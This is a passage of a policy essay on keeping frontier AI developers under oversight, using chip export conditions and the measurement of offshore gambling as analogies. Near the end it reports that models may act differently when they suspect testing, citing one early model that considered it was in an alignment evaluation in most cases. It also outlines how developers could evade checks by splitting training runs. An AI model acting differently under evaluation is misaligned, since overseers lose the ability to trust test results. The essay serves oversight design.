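Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think matches xAI's much larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Limits on chips can therefore delay the development of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it permanently. They work better against the most capable models, because the leading developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models and still want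 as many chips as they can get.

**Several sites.** A developer could also divide a training run among many data centres. Twenty American sites of 50 MW each would have about as much power as New Carlisle, but each would be smaller than the sites Epoch AI normally tracks. Chips would sometimes sit idle while waiting for data from another city, so the run would probably be slower or need more chips. Dividing the run makes it harder to detect from the air but doesn't reduce the number of chips the developer must buy, so sales records would be more useful here than satellite images.

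**Chinese chips.** A developer that loses its American supply might turn to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia. A memory shortage will probably limit Huawei's output for several more years. Huawei could still supply a frontier developer if the Chinese government gave that developer priority, but the government is unlikely to do so while Chinese developers are short of chips themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the United States also claims that using advanced Chinese chips anywhere can break its export rules, because their makers probably used American technology without permission.

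American chip controls mostly depend on a buyer's country, not its behavior. A careless developer in Texas can buy Blackwell chips that a careful one in Shanghai can't. Supporters often defend the controls as a way to keep the United States ahead. McGuire, for instance, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep them because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. That may be a good reason for the policy, but it has little to do with whether developers test their models. The H200 decision also showed that the government would relax a security control in exchange for money. A country that sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back will be less willing to accept safety inspections from the same government.

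### Turning a refusal into a condition

A buyer has a reason to accept oversight if doing so gets it chips, but not if the government refuses to sell to it regardless. The table lists ways governments could change each control. None of the safety terms in it is law today, although the chip sales to Gulf states already carry terms on security and reporting.

| Control | As a refusal | As a condition |
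|---|---|---|
| **Chip licence** | The buyer gets no chips | The buyer gets chips in instalments, and inspectors visit before each one |
| **Cloud service** | The provider turns the customer away | The provider accepts a very large training run once the developer has registered it with a regulator |
| **Location check** | The seller looks for missing chips | The seller keeps supporting chips only at sites that inspectors can enter |
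| **Control on weights** | The weights stay in the country | The developer may move them once the new host agrees to equivalent oversight, including of internal use |

Instalments are important because a developer keeps the chips it already has. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a developer started level with its rivals and got no more chips while they kept growing at that rate, it would have 38% as much compute as they do after one year and 15% after two. Cutting off supply is therefore a serious threat to a company that wants to train the best models, but a weak one to a company that already has a dangerous model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. To stop it running the model, the government needs a cloud company that can switch off the service or a host country that can close the data centre.

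Licence conditions also have to specify the conduct a government cares about, because counting chips won't reveal that a developer skipped its safety tests. A licence could require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it internally, report serious incidents promptly, and let inspectors see the test results. The government would need staff who can judge those results, which export officials generally can't do without help.

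Only a few governments can set such terms. The United States has the most power over chips, and the Netherlands and Taiwan have some through ASML and TSMC. The EU has little control over chip supply, but its members can attach conditions to data centres on their territory, for example when they grant building permits or electricity connections.

Another gap in export licences is that they apply only when chips, technology or weights go abroad or to a foreigner, so an American developer that buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas does not need one. If the United States put safety terms only on exports, a developer could avoid them by staying at home. The United States would also need a domestic law with the same requirements. Together, the two would work like Britain's point-of-consumption rule for gambling, because a developer would face the same tests in Texas and Abu Dhabi and could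 not avoid them by moving.

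## Checking whether oversight still holds

A regulator that sets conditions for AI developers must also check whether dangerous work has moved out of its sight. Gambling regulators have been bad at this. Offshore betting has existed for more than 20 years, yet two recent estimates of Europe's illegal market, both paid for by gambling businesses, differ by a factor of eight. A frontier developer should be easier to watch because it needs huge data centres, but much of the evidence about what happens inside them comes from the developer itself.

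### How the Nordic countries measured offshore gambling

Marionneau and colleagues found 32 reports that estimated offshore gambling in Denmark, Finland, Norway or Sweden. Governments paid for 18 of them and the gambling industry for 11. Of the 24 that estimated revenue, 19 used data from H2 Gambling Capital. Two reports may therefore give similar estimates only because both used that company's data.

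H2 gives no margins of error, and it revises old figures without explaining what changed. In 2022 it forecast that the Nordic offshore market would be worth more than €1.3 billion in 2023. By spring 2023 it had lowered that estimate to below €1 billion, but any government report that had quoted the first figure still contained it.

Industry-funded reports tended to show more offshore gambling, though the average gap was small. For Sweden in 2020, licensed firms' share of revenue was 83% in industry-funded reports and 85% in government reports. Individual choices of method made a bigger difference. In a 2023 survey for Sweden's online gambling association, the licensed share was 77% if the analysts left out people who didn't know whether their site had a licence, and 85% if they counted those people as customers of licensed sites.

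Another Swedish report, paid for by the betting company ATG, started from visits to websites. To turn visits into money, its analysts had to assume how much more people spend on an offshore site:

licensed share of revenue = 1 ÷ (1 + k × r)

If an offshore visit brings in 10 times as much money as a licensed one, licensed sites' share of the money in late 2023 was 83%, and if it brings in 20 times as much, their share was 70%. Those results imply about one offshore visit for every 50 licensed ones, so if both kinds of visit brought in the same amount, the licensed share would be 98%.

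Marionneau and colleagues found no empirical basis for either multiplier. Some multiplier is reasonable, since offshore gamblers in the Finnish survey described earlier spent seven times as much as other online gamblers. But that figure includes their spending on licensed sites, and it compares spending per person rather than per visit.

### Two estimates for Europe

One report put unregulated online gambling in the EU at €91.6 billion for 2025, or 72% of the market. It continues a series by Yield Sec, the monitoring company that also produced the American estimate mentioned earlier. In the other report, the consultancies Regulus Partners and Helios expected Europe's black market to reach up to €13 billion by the end of 2026, after growing by 18% a year since 2019 (Macedo, 2026, *Europe's black market has grown 18% annually since 2019 says Euromat report*). Taking off a year's growth gives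 about €11 billion for 2025.

The funders' interests do not explain the gap, because both funders compete with online gambling and would gain from a crackdown on illegal sites. Yield Sec works for the European Casino Association, which represents land-based casinos, and the consultancies worked for Euromat, which represents the gaming-machine industry. Geography does not explain the gap either, because the lower estimate covers 28 countries, including Britain, which is outside the EU.

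Different definitions could explain part of the gap between the two estimates, if the higher one counts grey-market firms and the lower one does not. But if unlicensed firms earned €91.6 billion and that was 72% of the market, licensed firms earned about €36 billion. For definitions to explain the whole gap, the firms counted only in the higher estimate would have to earn about €80 billion, more than twice as much as all the licensed firms combined. By comparison, Flutter, the world's largest online gambling company, reported revenue of about $14 billion for 2024, most of it from outside the EU.

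The method is therefore the most likely main cause. Yield Sec estimates revenue from the audience it observes online. The consultancies also looked at web traffic, and attributed about 64% of it to 25 operators. As the Swedish example shows, analysts can get very different revenue estimates from similar traffic by changing one assumption about spending.

As a rough check, the Dutch regulator's figures imply about €840 million of illegal gambling revenue in 2025, in a country with 4% of the EU's population. If people in every EU country lost as much per head, the total would be €21 billion, about twice the lower estimate and less than a quarter of the higher one. The higher estimate therefore looks much too large, although the Netherlands may not be typical and its regulator often revises its figures.

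It also conflicts with another figure the industry has promoted. *Illegal gambling networks exploit vulnerable Britons*, from the Betting and Gaming Council, cites a Fincord Intelligence report that put illegal online gambling at around $50 billion worldwide in 2025. The Council is the main association of British gambling companies.

### Why a small share of people can mean a large share of money

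In November 2025 the Gambling Commission decided not to publish any estimate of how much money Britons lose on illegal sites. It had considered three methods. One was surveys, which it rejected because people remember their gambling losses badly. Another was to compare traffic to legal and illegal sites, but an error of half a percentage point in the result would change the estimate by about £34.5 million.

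The third method was to multiply the time people spend on illegal sites by what gamblers typically lose per minute. That requires knowing what they play, because on licensed sites a minute of casino games brings in £1.12 and a minute of bingo £0.07. The Commission's evidence on what people play on illegal sites came from only 117 people, and it had no usable figure for betting.

A year later the Commission published a survey of how many people use illegal sites. Halvorsen reports that about 1% of British adults (roughly half a million people) and 4% of online gamblers had used one in the past year.

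The number could be too high or too low. The Commission has warned that the same survey may overestimate how many people gamble (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission GSGB*), probably because gamblers are more willing to answer questions about gambling. But the number could also be too low, because many people do not know that a site is illegal. In one of the Swedish surveys, 3% of gamblers said they had used an offshore site and another 17% were not sure.

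*Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that critics of the baseline replied that prevalence is not the same as revenue. They are right, because illegal sites' share of revenue also depends on how much each gambler loses. Suppose 4 out of every 100 online gamblers use illegal sites, and all 100 also use licensed ones. If each of the four loses as much on illegal sites as the average gambler loses on licensed ones, illegal sites take about 4% of the money. If each loses ten times as much, they take 29%. Finland had a similar gap in 2019, when about 6% of the population gambled offshore but nearly half of online spending went to offshore sites.

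Other figures look large because they measure stakes rather than revenue. PoliticsHome's *Shock new study reveals 1.5m Brits stake up to £4.3bn* describes an industry survey in which £2.7 billion of the total staked went to illegal websites and the rest to underground venues. A gambler who bets the same £10 repeatedly adds £10 to the total each time. If the illegal sites kept 5% of stakes, their revenue would be about £135 million, or 2% of what licensed online firms earned in 2023–24.

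### How the figures enter arguments about rules

Nordic regulators told Marionneau and colleagues that gambling companies publish high estimates of offshore gambling to oppose stricter laws. British companies make the same argument about tax. One speaker at an industry event said that raising taxes on licensed firms while tightening regulation pushes gambling into the black market (PoliticsHome).

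Critics also choose their figures selectively. An opinion article on PoliticsHome puts the illegal share at about 4% of all British gambling, or less than 2% excluding children and people who have barred themselves from gambling. The first figure is low partly because the total includes the lottery and betting shops. The second leaves out the people the rules most need to protect.

Dan Waugh of Regulus Partners has accused the Commission of publishing survey results it knows to be inaccurate, and he expects it to use them to justify tighter controls and higher taxes (SBC News, 2026). His firm also writes estimates for the industry, including the Euromat report and one for the World Gaming and Betting Alliance that put unlicensed gambling at $14 billion in six markets (Johnny K., 2026, *WGBA Report*).

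The industry replies that regulators are missing real leakage. In *Every customer lost to the illegal market should be a concern*, Hurst writes for the Betting and Gaming Council that campaigners are wrong to call the problem exaggerated. She has a good point about blind spots, because the Commission finds illegal sites through search engines and affiliates and so can miss casinos that recruit through Telegram or WhatsApp. It also has to guess how much traffic VPNs hide. Livesley explains that the Commission added 30% to its figures to account for this, and that VPN use then jumped in July 2025 and settled at about 40% above its earlier level.

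Ian Angus, the Commission's policy director, has accepted part of the industry's argument. "We do expect illegal gambling to grow as a result of the Budget," he said after the government announced the 40% duty on online casino games (Focus Gaming News' *BGC AGM focuses on black market gambling threat to UK market*).

To show that a particular rule caused hidden gambling, someone has to measure the market in the same way before and after the rule. Britain introduced its point-of-consumption rule in 2014 but published its first survey baseline 12 years later, so nobody can tell whether 1% is higher or lower than before. An AI regulator should publish its method and a first set of figures before a new duty takes effect, so that it can check a developer's warning that the duty is driving work abroad.

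### What a regulator could measure for AI

| What to measure | Where the information could come from | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Location and ownership of large chip clusters** | Suppliers' sales records, cloud contracts, satellite images | Smuggled chips, and customers who rent through another company |
| **Where training runs take place** | Developers' declarations, cloud companies' records, electricity use | Runs that a developer divides among many sites |
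| **Serious incidents** | Developers, victims and security researchers | Incidents that nobody notices |
| **Staff moves** | Each research team's headcount by country | People who work remotely, and their reasons for moving |
| **Gaps between disclosed and observed capability** | Independent tests, set against what the developer has published | Models that testers cannot reach |

No single row is enough, but a regulator can check one source against another. Suppose a developer declares 500,000 chips and its suppliers' records show 520,000. The missing 20,000 may be broken or still in a warehouse. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that speed, together they would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about five months:

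10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 12.5 million seconds

The regulator therefore has a few months to locate the chips. It would have much less time if 200,000 were missing, because that many chips could do the same work in two weeks.

Incident reports are harder to interpret. A rise may mean that models have become more dangerous or that developers have become more honest. A better measure is how many incidents the regulator hears about from both the developer and someone else. Biologists use the same idea to count fish in a lake. If a developer reports 20 incidents, outsiders report 10, and 5 are on both lists, the developer has reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reports the rest at the same rate, there were about 40:

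20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40

The two lists contain only 25 different incidents, so about 15 would be unknown to the regulator. The true number is probably higher, because a serious attack on another company is likely to appear on both lists, while a failure inside the developer's own network is likely to appear on neither. The numbers are too small to justify a fine, but they give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

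When staff move, a regulator should look mainly at where the people who can start or stop a training run are based. If they have all left and the local office has only lawyers and sales staff, inspectors there will learn little, as Estonian officials found with crypto companies. Researchers change jobs for many reasons, and the regulator should not track each of them.

### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

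The last row of the table requires someone with access to unreleased models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given access similar to an employee's to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

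OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines agreed subjects and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first results show that this access is useful but limited. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have found this discrepancy without internal data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers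 move faster. Readers must therefore largely trust METR's reasoning.

Access agreements also can't ensure that test results show how a model behaves elsewhere, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

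Evaluators' access after a move would depend mostly on the company. A bank cannot refuse its examiners, who have legal powers, whereas METR and the others have access because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it. But a private agreement can still apply abroad, where a regulator's powers may not, so a developer that moved to Paris or Abu Dhabi could keep its evaluators.

Relocation could also leave the evaluators behind. A new parent company might not honour the agreement, and a host government could refuse the evaluators visas or treat the models as state secrets. The United States could obstruct them too. Under an order like the June 2026 one, Anthropic would have needed a licence before any foreign evaluator could use its best models. OpenAI's evaluators might miss a project that moved abroad if it was outside their agreed subjects.

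Unlike the monitors at Binance, the AI evaluators can publish their findings, but they have no legal power to stay inside the company. A government could give them that power by making embedded access a condition of selling in its market or receiving chips. The condition should cover every company in the developer's group, wherever it is based, and require evaluators to tell the regulator promptly if their access shrinks.

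### Warning signs

Each sign below has a possible innocent explanation, which the regulator should check before it acts.

| Warning sign | Measure it calls into question | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| **A developer stops selling its best model in a country but keeps using it internally** | Rules tied to sales | The model failed a safety test |
| **A reseller's revenue jumps after a payment ban** | Payment bans | The reseller won customers for other models |
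| **Visits to a blocked service fall while downloads of similar open-weight models rise** | Access blocks | The new models are cheaper or better |
| **Suppliers' records show more chips than the developer declares** | Chip licences and checks by cloud companies | Chips are in transit or awaiting repair |
| **The local representative cannot produce test records** | Prosecution and fines, which depend on evidence | The developer is changing its record-keeping |
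| **A host country's testers approve every model they examine** | Mutual recognition of tests | Developers fix faults before the final test |
| **Victims report incidents before the developer does** | Incident-reporting duties | The developer was still investigating, within the legal deadline |
| **Evaluators lose access to a team or a data centre, or their reports come out late** | Embedded evaluation | The agreement was due for renewal |
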